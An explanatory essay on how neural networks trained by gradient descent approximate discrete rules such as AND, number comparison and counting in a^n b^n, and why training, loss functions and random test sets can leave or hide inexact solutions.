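# Why neural networks trained by gradient descent approximate discrete rules, and how the approximation fails

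## What does it mean to learn a discrete rule only approximately?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples. Many of the tasks people train networks on follow a definite rule, such as taking the AND of two truth values, finding the larger of two numbers, or adding two binary numbers. Such a rule is discrete, meaning that it works on symbols and gives exactly one right answer for every well-formed input. The network works with real numbers that vary smoothly, and the usual training procedure only reduces its errors. So a network can answer every example in a test correctly while computing just an approximation of the rule.

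### Units, Boolean functions and training

A neural network consists of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The simplest activation function is a hard step, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Units pass their outputs to other units, usually layer by layer, and those between the inputs and the final output are called hidden units.

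A Boolean function has inputs and an output that each take one of two values, usually written 0 and 1, sometimes −1 and +1. *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights* (Kilic, Sima and Bruck, 2022) calls a Boolean function a linear threshold function if a single step unit can compute it. AND is a linear threshold function because, with a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, the weighted sum exceeds the threshold only when both inputs are 1. Exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is not a linear threshold function, so a network of step units needs a hidden unit to compute it. According to the blog essay *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, one unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, all except XOR and its negation.

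Training starts from small random weights. An example is run through the network, and a single number, the loss, measures how far the output is from the correct one. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to do this calculation for hidden units too, by passing error signals backward from the output layer, hence the name back-propagation.

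Gradient descent needs useful slopes, but a hard step is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth function, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs from near 0 to near 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. They noted that the sigmoid cannot reach 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights, so they set their training targets at 0.1 and 0.9, though they still described them as 0 and 1.

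### Three senses of "exact"

A network of sigmoids, then, is never literally Boolean, and the claim that it has learned a Boolean rule exactly can mean several things.

A network can learn a discrete rule exactly in three senses. Its answers are exact if its final output, rounded to 0 or 1 (thresholding), matches the rule on every well-formed input, including untested ones. A setting of the weights with this property is called an exact solution. The network's signals are two-valued if the numbers passed between units are 0 or 1, or so close that the difference doesn't affect any later unit. Its weights are discrete if they are simple numbers such as −1, 0 and 1, and a person can read the network as a circuit diagram.

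A network can give the right answer for every input without its output values or its weights being exact. Rumelhart and colleagues drew an XOR network by hand, with a hidden unit that computes AND (weights +1 and +1, threshold 1.5) and an output unit that takes +1 from each input and −2 from the hidden unit. They then trained networks on XOR by gradient descent. After 558 passes through the four input patterns, one network had weights of −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. With the output unit's bias of 6.3, those weights give about 0.89 when one input is on and 0.11 when both are, which round to the correct answers, 1 and 0. XOR has only four possible inputs, so checking all four settles whether the network's answers are right.

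By contrast, Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks without gradient descent. Every unit outputs strictly −1 or +1, and the weights usually come out equivalent to −1, 0 and +1. With TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1, AND in such a network is the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the majority value of three inputs, one fixed at FALSE. Fixing the third input at TRUE instead gives OR. Their network for multiplying two 2-bit numbers came out as eight ANDs, one OR and three NOTs. A reader can follow the wiring and see, for instance, that the last bit of the product is the AND of the last bits of the factors. The trained XOR network can't be read this way without some reverse engineering.

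### A chain of AND gates

The difference between 0.89 and 1 doesn't matter for a single gate if the answer is still right. It starts to matter when one gate's output becomes another gate's input.

Take AND as one sigmoid unit with the same weight w on both inputs:

output = σ(w(x₁ + x₂) − 1.5w)

With w = 4, the unit outputs 0.88 for (1,1) and 0.12 for (1,0), which are both correct after thresholding. If a second, identical gate receives 0.88 on both inputs, it outputs 0.74. A third gate that receives 0.74 on both inputs outputs 0.48, which thresholds to FALSE when the answer should be TRUE. This happens even though each gate, after thresholding, is correct on all four pairs of binary inputs. With w = 20, the first gate outputs 0.99995, and so does every gate after it.

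The difference comes from the margin, which is the smallest distance between a unit's weighted sum and its decision threshold over all relevant inputs. Here the possible sums are 0, w and 2w and the threshold is 1.5w, so the margin is w/2, which is 2 for the weak gate and 10 for the strong one. A sigmoid 10 units past its threshold is saturated, meaning its output is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in input barely affect it. This lets the strong gate correct small errors, turning an input slightly below 1 into an output very close to 1, whereas the weak gate passes the error on and adds its own.

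The dividing line between the two is at about w = 7.2, by the same arithmetic. Above it, the value settles at a stable level near 1, however long the chain. Below it, the value eventually falls, though near the line this can take many gates. At w = 7, a single gate is nearly correct, with outputs of 0.97 for (1,1) and 0.03 for (1,0). The chain holds TRUE through seventeen gates, so tests on chains up to that length would find nothing wrong, but the eighteenth gate outputs 0.31.

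Rounding after every gate would keep even the weakest of these chains correct, but people who test networks generally round only once, at the end. The blog essay *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes an AND unit with no sigmoid and a weight of 1/3 on each input. Its outputs are 0, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.666, which match AND after rounding. The essay warns that this binarized view leaves out a good deal once outputs feed further units. If both inputs to a second such unit are 0.666, it outputs 0.44, which rounds to FALSE instead of TRUE.

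The published counterpart of this toy example uses finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move among a fixed set of states. A recurrent network, which feeds its outputs back in at each symbol, can imitate one, and a string of a thousand symbols acts like a chain of a thousand gates. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, set the weights of such a network by hand, giving them all a common strength H. They encoded a random automaton with 100 states and tested the network on 1,000 strings of length 1,000. The network classified poorly at low H, improved steeply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3. They also proved that for any finite automaton, some finite H works for strings of every length, because the high and low signals then settle at two stable levels. So a smooth network with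 finite weights can follow a discrete rule exactly.

Omlin and Giles chose their weights, but gradient descent has to find them. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained their networks on examples in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*. The networks formed clusters of internal values that stood for the automaton's states, but the clusters became unstable as the test strings got longer. Training tends to stop before the weights are large enough to keep the clusters stable, because the gain from enlarging them shrinks along with the error.

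### Comparing two numbers

AND tolerates imprecise weights because its two weights are equal and its threshold is well away from the sums on either side. Comparing two numbers tolerates much less imprecision. For two m-bit binary numbers, LEFT and RIGHT, the comparison function outputs 1 if LEFT is at least RIGHT and 0 otherwise. Kilic and colleagues give the three-bit version as a single threshold unit, which checks whether 4x₃ + 2x₂ + x₁ ≥ 4y₃ + 2y₂ + y₁. The bits of LEFT get weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, the bits of RIGHT get −1, −2, −4 and so on, and the weighted sum is LEFT minus RIGHT.

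That difference is always a whole number, so the best threshold is −1/2, halfway between "equal" and "one too small". The margin is then 1/2 for numbers of any length, while the largest weight doubles with every added bit. For 8-bit numbers the largest weight is 128, so the margin is 1/256 of it, compared with half of a weight in the AND gate. A sigmoid with these weights outputs a value very close to 0 or 1 for most pairs of numbers, but it outputs 0.62 when the two are equal and 0.38 when LEFT is smaller by one.

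Kilic and colleagues explain that threshold functions in general need weights that grow exponentially with the number of inputs when a single unit computes them, so the large weights are not specific to this way of writing the function. The alternative is to use more units. For the related function that checks whether two numbers are equal, they construct a two-layer circuit using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. For the comparison function, they prove that two-layer circuits exist with weights that grow in proportion to the number of bits, but they do not construct one.

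Gradient descent can find place values like these. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to recognize six-bit strings that read the same in both directions. The weights on each side of the midpoint settled into the ratio 1:2:4, with opposite signs on the two sides, so the weighted sum is zero only when the string is symmetric. Apart from a common scale factor, the weights form a discrete pattern. This surprised the researchers, who had not thought of such an economical solution.

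A unit can also get nearly every comparison right without computing the comparison function. Suppose it ignores the last bit of both numbers. For random 8-bit numbers, it goes wrong only when the first seven bits agree, LEFT ends in 0 and RIGHT ends in 1. This happens for one pair in 512, so its accuracy is 99.8%. One could find the error by testing all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, which is too many to test.

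### The 1986 autoencoder

When a network gives the right answers, it is easy to assume that its internal signals are two-valued even if they aren't. This happened in one of the founding demonstrations of back-propagation. In a 1986 book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues described an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input at its output after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Theirs had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and they trained it on eight patterns, each with a single 1. Three two-valued units have exactly eight joint states, so the natural solution is to give each pattern its own 3-bit number. They state in a figure caption that the system learns to do exactly this, but Elser and Lal observe forty years later that the codes often contained the value 1/2, a sigmoid's least saturated output.

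The original table bears them out. Four of the eight codes contain a .5:

| Pattern (position of the 1) | Hidden code |
|---|---|
| 1 | .5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 6 | .5, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 1, 0, .5 |
| 8 | 0, 0, .5 |

Rumelhart and colleagues mention the intermediate values in their text and report that training often does produce codes of only zeros and ones. But the code in the table is not strictly binary, and no simple rounding makes it so. Rounding every .5 up to 1 gives patterns 6 and 7 the same code, and rounding every .5 down to 0 gives patterns 1 and 8 the same code. The network's answers are perfect, but they depend on a third value, .5, which the description of the code as binary leaves out.

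Elser and Lal point to a practical drawback. If the code were strictly binary, the second half of the network would work as a generator, producing the eight patterns from the eight 3-bit numbers. With the codes in the table, 000, 001, 100 and 101 belong to no pattern, and we can't predict what the network would output for them.

### Rounded weights, changed inputs

Rounding the autoencoder's hidden values is a small example of quantization, the practice of storing weights or activations in few bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Engineers quantize networks to make them faster and cheaper to run, but Kilic and colleagues note that this reduces accuracy somewhat. Quantization could easily cause errors in the comparison unit, because its weights run from 1 to 128 and its margin is only 1/2.

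Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and the inputs it is given later. The unit that ignores the last bit is right on 99.8% of random 8-bit pairs. If the later inputs are only pairs in which RIGHT is larger by one, it is wrong on half of them.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network answer wrongly. Even an exact solution can be vulnerable to one. Suppose the comparison unit has its correct weights and receives two equal numbers that both begin with a 1. Lowering the first bit of LEFT from 1 to 0.995 reduces the weighted sum by 0.64, which is more than the margin, so the output flips. The rule is defined only for bits of 0 and 1, so following it exactly on well-formed inputs doesn't prevent this failure.

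## Why does training stop short of an exact solution the network can represent?

Gradient descent changes a weight only as far as the change reduces the loss. With the loss that most classifiers and language models use, the reduction from a more confident answer shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The weights therefore keep moving slowly toward values that would make the network's signals two-valued, but don't reach them in any practical amount of training. The rest of the shortfall arises because the weights that best fit the training examples often don't implement the rule.

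### The fading slope

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Take one training example with two possible answers, and let z be the network's score for the correct one, so that its probability is the sigmoid σ(z). The loss is then

L(z) = −ln σ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z))

When the score z is 0, the network gives both answers equal probability and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.0067 at z = 5 and to 0.000045 at z = 10, but it is never zero at a finite score.

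To see how fast z grows, suppose training adjusts z directly, in steps so small that z moves continuously. This idealization is called gradient flow. The speed of z equals the downward slope of the loss:

dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z)

Rearranging gives (1 + e^z) dz = dt, and integrating from z = 0 at time 0 gives

t = z + e^z − 1

For large z the exponential dominates, so z grows like ln t. Reaching z = 5 takes 152 units of time. Reaching z = 10 takes 22,035, about 145 times as long, and z = 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as z = 10.

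In the chain of AND gates, the first gate's score z for the input (1,1) is its margin, w/2. Training must reach z = 10 to produce the strong gate (w = 20), but only z = 2 to produce the weak gate (w = 4), which takes about 8 units of time. Both gates have the same accuracy, since the thresholded answer is right as soon as z is above zero. A real network has many weights behind each score, so its numbers will differ, but its loss flattens in the same way.

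Many training recipes also add a penalty on large weights, to discourage the network from fitting accidents of the training data. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights and an L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, each multiplied by a chosen constant λ. In the example with one score, adding 0.01·z²/2 to the loss pulls z back with a force of 0.01z. The two forces balance where

1/(1 + e^z) = 0.01z

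which happens at z ≈ 3.4, a probability of about 0.97. More training changes nothing after that. Making the penalty ten times weaker moves the stopping point only to about 5.2. An AND gate whose margin stopped at 3.4 would have a weight of about 6.7, just short of the 7.2 it needs to hold TRUE along a chain of any length.

### Toward the widest margin

With many weights, the direction of the weight vector matters as well as its size. The comparison unit works because its weights are in the ratio 1:2:4 and so on, and multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't correct wrong ratios.

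Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent settles on in the simplest case, a single linear unit trained on data that some setting of its weights classifies perfectly. They proved that no finite setting minimizes the loss, and that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. The margin here is a distance in input space, so scaling up all the weights together does not widen it. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights converge to this direction because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score. After a while, only the examples closest to the boundary contribute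 noticeably, and their updates move the boundary away from them.

Convergence is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in direction falls only like 1/ln t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) simulated gradient flow on the comparison function, using a small training set for which the maximum-margin classifier is guaranteed to be exact. Slow convergence was therefore the only obstacle, yet they still had to plot training time on an exponential scale to show when the unit became exact.

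Larger steps help with this. In the example with one score, if the step size grew as the slope shrank, so that every step moved z by the same amount, reaching z = 10 would take only twice as many steps as reaching z = 5. For linear classifiers, Ji and Telgarsky proved that aggressive step sizes speed up the margin's convergence from 1/ln t to 1/t, according to *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020). *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports experiments suggesting that faster convergence might extend to nonlinear networks. György and colleagues think it is still unclear whether such steps can be used for large language models.

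The theorem covers only linear units trained by plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, leads to a different preferred direction. Later work, including a paper by Lyu and Li, reaches similar maximum-margin conclusions for some deep networks.

### When the widest margin breaks the rule

Maximum-margin training places the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, which may not be where the rule puts it. Training can therefore move a unit that is already exact away from the rule, as a small example shows.

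A unit with the weighted sum x − 7.5 follows the rule "output 1 if the number is at least 8" without error on whole numbers from 0 to 10. Suppose that unit is then trained on two examples, 3 with the answer 0 and 8 with the answer 1. It already gets both right, but its weighted sum for 8 is only 0.5, so the gradient of the loss is not zero. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weighted sum to 1.30x − 7.46. The total loss drops from 0.485 to 0.080, but the dividing point moves from 7.5 to about 5.7, so the unit gets 6 and 7 wrong. With further training, the dividing point settles at 5.5, halfway between the two examples.

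If the starting weights are twenty times as large, the same thing happens extremely slowly, because the score on the 8 begins at 10, where the loss is nearly flat. Under gradient flow, the unit first gets 7 wrong at about time 30 million, compared with 0.03 for the original weights. An exact solution with strongly saturated units can therefore look stable throughout any realistic training run, even though it is not a minimum of the loss.

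György and colleagues report this kind of unlearning in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They cite a talk by Van den Broeck, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* (2023), as showing that a transformer that starts with weights that solve a logical reasoning problem exactly can lose that exactness when trained on instances of the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues, including Van den Broeck, constructed such weights in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They set the weights of BERT, an early transformer language model, by hand for a task they call SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts and some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the task is to decide whether a given statement follows. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer carries out one round of deduction. This model solved every problem of up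 to ten steps.

György and colleagues explain the unlearning by analogy with the comparison function. Cross-entropy pulls the weights toward the maximum-margin solution for the training set, which is not exact unless the set is very large or carefully chosen. They add that training on the 0/1 loss, which counts errors, would have avoided the problem, since an exact solution has no errors to reduce. But the 0/1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. More tentatively, they suggest the hinge loss, which becomes zero once each score passes a fixed level, but consider it a poor fit for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from many candidates.

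The evidence for the transformer case is thin. Van den Broeck's slides for a July 2023 talk with the same title show the hand-built weights and that ordinary training fails to find them, but they don't include the experiment that starts from exact weights. György and colleagues give no figures for that experiment, so it is unclear how much accuracy the network lost or how quickly. The two-example unit shows that the mechanism is real, but György and colleagues only infer that it explains what happened in the transformer.

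### Do transformers saturate anyway?

If weights grow only like ln t, a trained network should stay far from two-valued signals. Transformers seem to be an exception. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 checkpoints saved during the training of T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to √t, much faster than ln t.

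They also proved that if every weight grows without bound at the same rate, up to a constant factor, the network approaches a saturated one, in which hard steps replace the sigmoids. Attention also becomes discrete in a saturated transformer. Each attention head, which determines what positions in the text the network draws on, selects only the best-matching position, or averages equally over any that tie.

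Merrill and colleagues measured how close real models come to this state by multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 and comparing its internal representations before and after. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Small transformers with 38 million weights reached 1.00. T5 and XLNet reached at least 0.9 in their final layers, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer training, reached 0.65. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the larger models had saturated only partly.

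The growth may have little to do with the fading slope. In T5, the training steps were almost at right angles to the weight vector. The cosine of the angle between them peaked at about 0.15 and then fell toward zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles lengthens the vector whatever it does to the loss, and t such steps of constant size lengthen it in proportion to √t. In preliminary experiments by Merrill and colleagues, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, prevented the growth only when set higher than usual.

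Training therefore does not always leave weights too small to saturate. But a saturated network can follow the wrong discrete rule as consistently as the right one, and Merrill and colleagues' proof does not determine which rule it will follow. The survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) presents the idea that gradient descent favors saturated networks as a hypothesis about what networks can learn. The models in these measurements learned from ordinary text, which has no exact rule to check them against.

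### A network that counts

That check requires a task with a known rule and a network known to be able to follow it. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) used the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is determined, because there must be as many b's as a's and then the string must end.

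Their network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step and updates it by the formula

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

Lan and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the new content is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, and one of three memory values holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. When this difference reaches zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The gates are sigmoid units, and a bias of 127 keeps them fully open. A sigmoid at 127 differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away. Lan and colleagues call this the golden network, and it is correct for every n.

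Then they trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random starting weights, the penalty on the weights, and two common precautions against overfitting: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. They chose the network with the lowest loss on held-out strings. It had trained on strings with n up to 21, without any weight penalty.

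This network handles every string up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it predicts the end of the string one b too early. On strings with n from 1 to 1,500, it predicts 77.3% of the determined symbols correctly, while the golden network gets all of them. The held-out strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71, so selection favored networks that count correctly up to a point just short of where this one fails.

Its memory acts as a counter that leaks. For example, suppose the forget gate keeps 0.999 of the memory at each step and everything else is perfect. With 21 a's, the count correctly reaches zero during the 21st b. With 73 a's, it reaches zero after about 68 b's, five too early. The error grows roughly with the square of the length, so a gate accurate enough for 1,500 a's needs a score above 15, whereas 0.999 corresponds to a score of 6.9. By the formula for gradient flow, the higher score takes thousands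 of times as long to reach.

Fixing the leak would barely lower the training loss. The golden network and the best trained network have the same cross-entropy to three decimal places, 0.358. Long strings are also very rare. Lan and colleagues generated each string by adding another a–b pair with probability 0.7, so only about one string in 200 billion has n of 73 or more.

A trained network can even have a lower loss than the golden one. The best network trained without a penalty or early stopping reached a loss of 0.357 but only 65.0% accuracy on the long test. The golden network gives another a its true probability of 0.7, which a finite sample never matches exactly, so a network can get a lower training loss by fitting the frequencies in the sample. Fitting those frequencies doesn't have to make a network miscount, though.

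Weight penalties put the golden network at a further disadvantage. With λ = 0.1, the lowest L1-penalized loss that Lan and colleagues found near the golden network was 250, compared with 16.7 near the best trained one. With the L2 penalty, the values were 37,200 and 42.3. When they varied the golden weights along two random directions, they found points with a lower penalized loss and worse accuracy, so the golden network is not a minimum under either penalty. This also follows from the balance of forces above, because at a weight of 127 the cross-entropy has practically no slope to offset the penalty's.

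Lan and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the training objective, not from chance in the search for weights. Their experiment supports this for one small language and one architecture. For a simpler recurrent network, they cite El-Naggar and colleagues, who showed analytically in 2023 that the weights for perfect counting do not minimize cross-entropy or squared error.

### Starting gradient descent at the right answer

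If the objective is at fault, training should move away from an exact solution even when it starts there. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small recurrent networks on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, the language of correctly matched parentheses. The networks started with weights that solve the task exactly, called golden weights, and trained for 1,000 passes of gradient descent with Adam.

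They measured how far a network's cross-entropy on test strings was above the lowest possible value, as a percentage of that value. On Dyck-1 the golden network started with a gap of 0.8%. Training without a penalty raised the gap to 1.0%, an L2 penalty raised it to 4.4% and an L1 penalty to 5.0%. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ the gap went from 0.0% to 0.1% without a penalty, 0.9% with L1 and 2.1% with L2. The drift on aⁿbⁿ was smaller, at most 0.5%.

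In all three languages the weights left the golden setting, and the penalties caused most of the drift. The drift under cross-entropy alone was slight, as one would expect from a loss that is nearly flat around confident correct answers. Abudy and colleagues used a strong penalty (λ = 1) and one random seed, so the sizes of these gaps are less certain than their direction.

The measure is also a weak test of exactness. It weights test strings by their probability, so for aⁿbⁿ a network could miscount every string beyond n = 72 and its gap would hardly change. The Dyck-1 test contains only strings of up to ten symbols.

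### Simple weights instead of small ones

Both research groups propose replacing the penalty on the size of weights with one on their complexity. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle (MDL), which prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data. The objective is

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the network's help. The second term is essentially the cross-entropy, because a well-predicted symbol needs few bits. So MDL amounts to ordinary training with |H| as the penalty.

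To compute |H|, Lan and colleagues and Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The code has one bit for the sign, followed by the numerator and the denominator in binary, each with a prefix that tells the reader how long it is. In this code +2/5 takes 13 bits:

- sign: 1
- numerator 2: 11010
- denominator 5: 1110101

By the same scheme, 1/10 also takes 13 bits, the golden network's constant of 127 takes 19, and 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 57. An L2 penalty reverses the order of the last two: it is 16,129 for 127 and about 0.0005 for 0.02234. Small weights can hold a lot of information in their later digits, including chance features of the training sample, and L1 and L2 regularization barely penalizes it.

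Under MDL the golden LSTM does better than the best trained one, with a total of about 3,920 against 5,880. Since their cross-entropies are nearly equal, the difference comes almost entirely from |H|. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained network, because gradient descent leaves arbitrary decimals in its weights. Lan and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000, but such a fraction can still take about 40 bits. The golden network was also the lowest point in the region they plotted. This is weaker evidence than their result for L1 and L2, because one lower point proves that a network is not a minimum, while a search along two random directions can miss lower points elsewhere.

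MDL shows what the usual penalties leave out, but it is harder to train with, because |H| has no useful slope. Changing a weight from 1/2 to 0.501, which is 501/1000, lengthens its encoding from 9 bits to 41, and gradient descent cannot follow such jumps. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and keeps those that score better. In one experiment it could change both the wiring and the weights, and in another only the weights. The table gives the gaps on test strings, in percent. "None" means no penalty, though the network's description length was still capped at three times that of the golden network.

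| Task | What could change | MDL | L1 | L2 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | wiring and weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿ | weights only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dyck-1 | wiring and weights | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-1 | weights only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 (two kinds of bracket) | wiring and weights | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Dyck-2 (two kinds of bracket) | weights only | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
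| Toy English | wiring and weights | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| Toy English | weights only | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

MDL has the smallest gap in almost every row. Its advantage on the two simplest languages nearly disappears when the wiring is fixed, which suggests that much of the gap there came from networks adding parts to memorize the sample. On Dyck-2 and Toy English, a fragment of English grammar with five words, large gaps remain even when only the weights can change.

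However, Abudy and colleagues put a golden network into the starting population, so the experiment mostly tests whether the search keeps an exact solution under a given objective, rather than whether it can find one. Under MDL, the search did not always keep it. On Dyck-2, with the wiring free to change, it replaced a golden network that takes 579 bits to describe with a 327-bit network that predicts slightly worse. The smaller network needed about 9 more bits to describe the training data but saved 252 bits on its own description, so it had the better MDL score. On Toy English, the network selected under MDL gave zero probability to a symbol that the grammar allows.

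More data would counteract this, because the total penalty for wrong predictions grows with the number of examples while |H| stays the same. If that penalty grows in proportion to the data, the exact Dyck-2 network would have scored better with about thirty times as much training data. But each run of the genetic algorithm already used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, on networks that fit in a few hundred or a few thousand bits. To go further, Abudy and colleagues suggest either faster hardware and software for this kind of search or a smooth substitute for |H| that gradient descent could minimize.

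## Can perfect test accuracy hide a wrong rule?

Perfect test accuracy can hide a wrong rule because a test only measures how often a network is wrong on the kind of input the test contains. The LSTM that miscounts long strings would pass almost any test made of random strings, because they are hardly ever long enough to trigger the error. Even when all inputs have the same length, two rules that differ only on rare inputs can be hard to tell apart on ordinary data. Which one the network learns then depends on the biases of the training method.

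### Average error and worst-case error

György and colleagues distinguish two goals of learning. In statistical learning, inputs come from a probability distribution, and the goal is a low average error, meaning a low probability of a wrong answer on a new input from that distribution. In exact learning, a term they take from Dana Angluin's work of the 1980s, the goal is a low worst-case error. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, one wrong answer on any well-formed input makes the worst-case error 1.

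The worst-case error equals the highest average error over all input distributions, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst input. So a network has learned a rule exactly if and only if it does well under every distribution.

Low average error is much easier to get than low worst-case error. If a single threshold unit with d inputs fits n random examples perfectly, classical learning theory guarantees that its average error shrinks roughly like d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds for any input distribution and any threshold function that produced the labels, because inputs that are rare in training are equally rare in the test, but no such guarantee exists for the worst case.

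Testing can also miss rare errors. A network that errs on a fraction p of inputs gets a perfect score on N random test inputs with probability (1 − p)^N. If it errs on one input in 10,000, it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 test inputs. If it errs on one in a million, the chance is 99%.

### Two rules that agree almost everywhere

György and colleagues turn this into a limit on all learners. Let h and h′ be two rules that disagree on a fraction p of inputs, and let a learner receive n random examples. The probability that the rules agree on every example is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np. If they do, both rules produce the same training set, so the learner returns the same function for both, and that function can't equal both h and h′. The probability of failing when the rule is h, plus the probability of failing when it is h′, is therefore at least 1 − np. With fewer than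 1/(2p) examples, this sum is above 1/2, so the learner fails on at least one of the rules with a probability of at least 1/4. More computing power doesn't help, because the training set doesn't contain the information needed to tell the rules apart.

György and colleagues apply the bound to comparing two m-bit numbers. Moving the comparison unit's threshold from −1/2 to +1/2 changes its rule from "LEFT is at least RIGHT" to "LEFT is greater than RIGHT". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for a fraction 2^(−m) of random pairs.

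A network that learned "greater than" when the rule was "at least" would be wrong on every pair of equal numbers and right on all other pairs. With 20-bit numbers, only one random pair in 1,048,576 is equal, so the network would be right on 99.9999% of random pairs. A training set of 100,000 random examples contains no equal pair 91% of the time. Equal pairs are so rare that any learner with fewer than 524,288 random examples has at least a 1/4 chance of failing on one of the two rules. With 32-bit numbers, only one pair in 4.3 billion is equal.

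Random pairs can be any pair, and the two answers are about equally common, so neither of two common explanations for such failures applies here: training data that leave out part of the input space, and imbalanced labels.

### Networks with no reason to prefer either rule

One objection to the bound is that it shows that a learner fails on one of two rules, when a person usually cares about only one. A program that ignores its training data and always returns the "at least" rule would be exact on that rule from the start.

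György and colleagues answer that networks have no such built-in preference. In a fully connected network, every unit of a layer receives all the outputs of the previous layer. If such a network starts with random weights, reordering the inputs the same way in every training example reorders the function it learns in that way too. Flipping every label flips its answers, provided that its output weights are as likely to start out positive as negative.

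Swapping LEFT and RIGHT in every example of a training set for "at least" and flipping every label produces a random training set for "greater than", because the new label is 1 exactly when the new LEFT is greater than the new RIGHT. The network is therefore equally likely to learn either rule. Since it fails on one of them with a probability of at least 1/4, it fails on each with at least that probability.

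A transformer treats positions differently, so the swap doesn't work for it. But its random starting weights are drawn the same way for every token. Exchanging the 0s and 1s in every input reverses the order of the two numbers, and the rest of the argument is the same.

A more general learner needs more examples, because each symmetry adds another version of the rule that the examples have to exclude. This argument depends on random starting weights. A network already trained on text no longer treats the digits 0 and 1 alike, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

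### Choosing the examples

These limits apply to random examples. A teacher who knows the rule can do far better by choosing the examples. If the unit for "at least 8" had trained on 7 and 8 instead of 3 and 8, its dividing point would have settled at 7.5 and it would have stayed exact.

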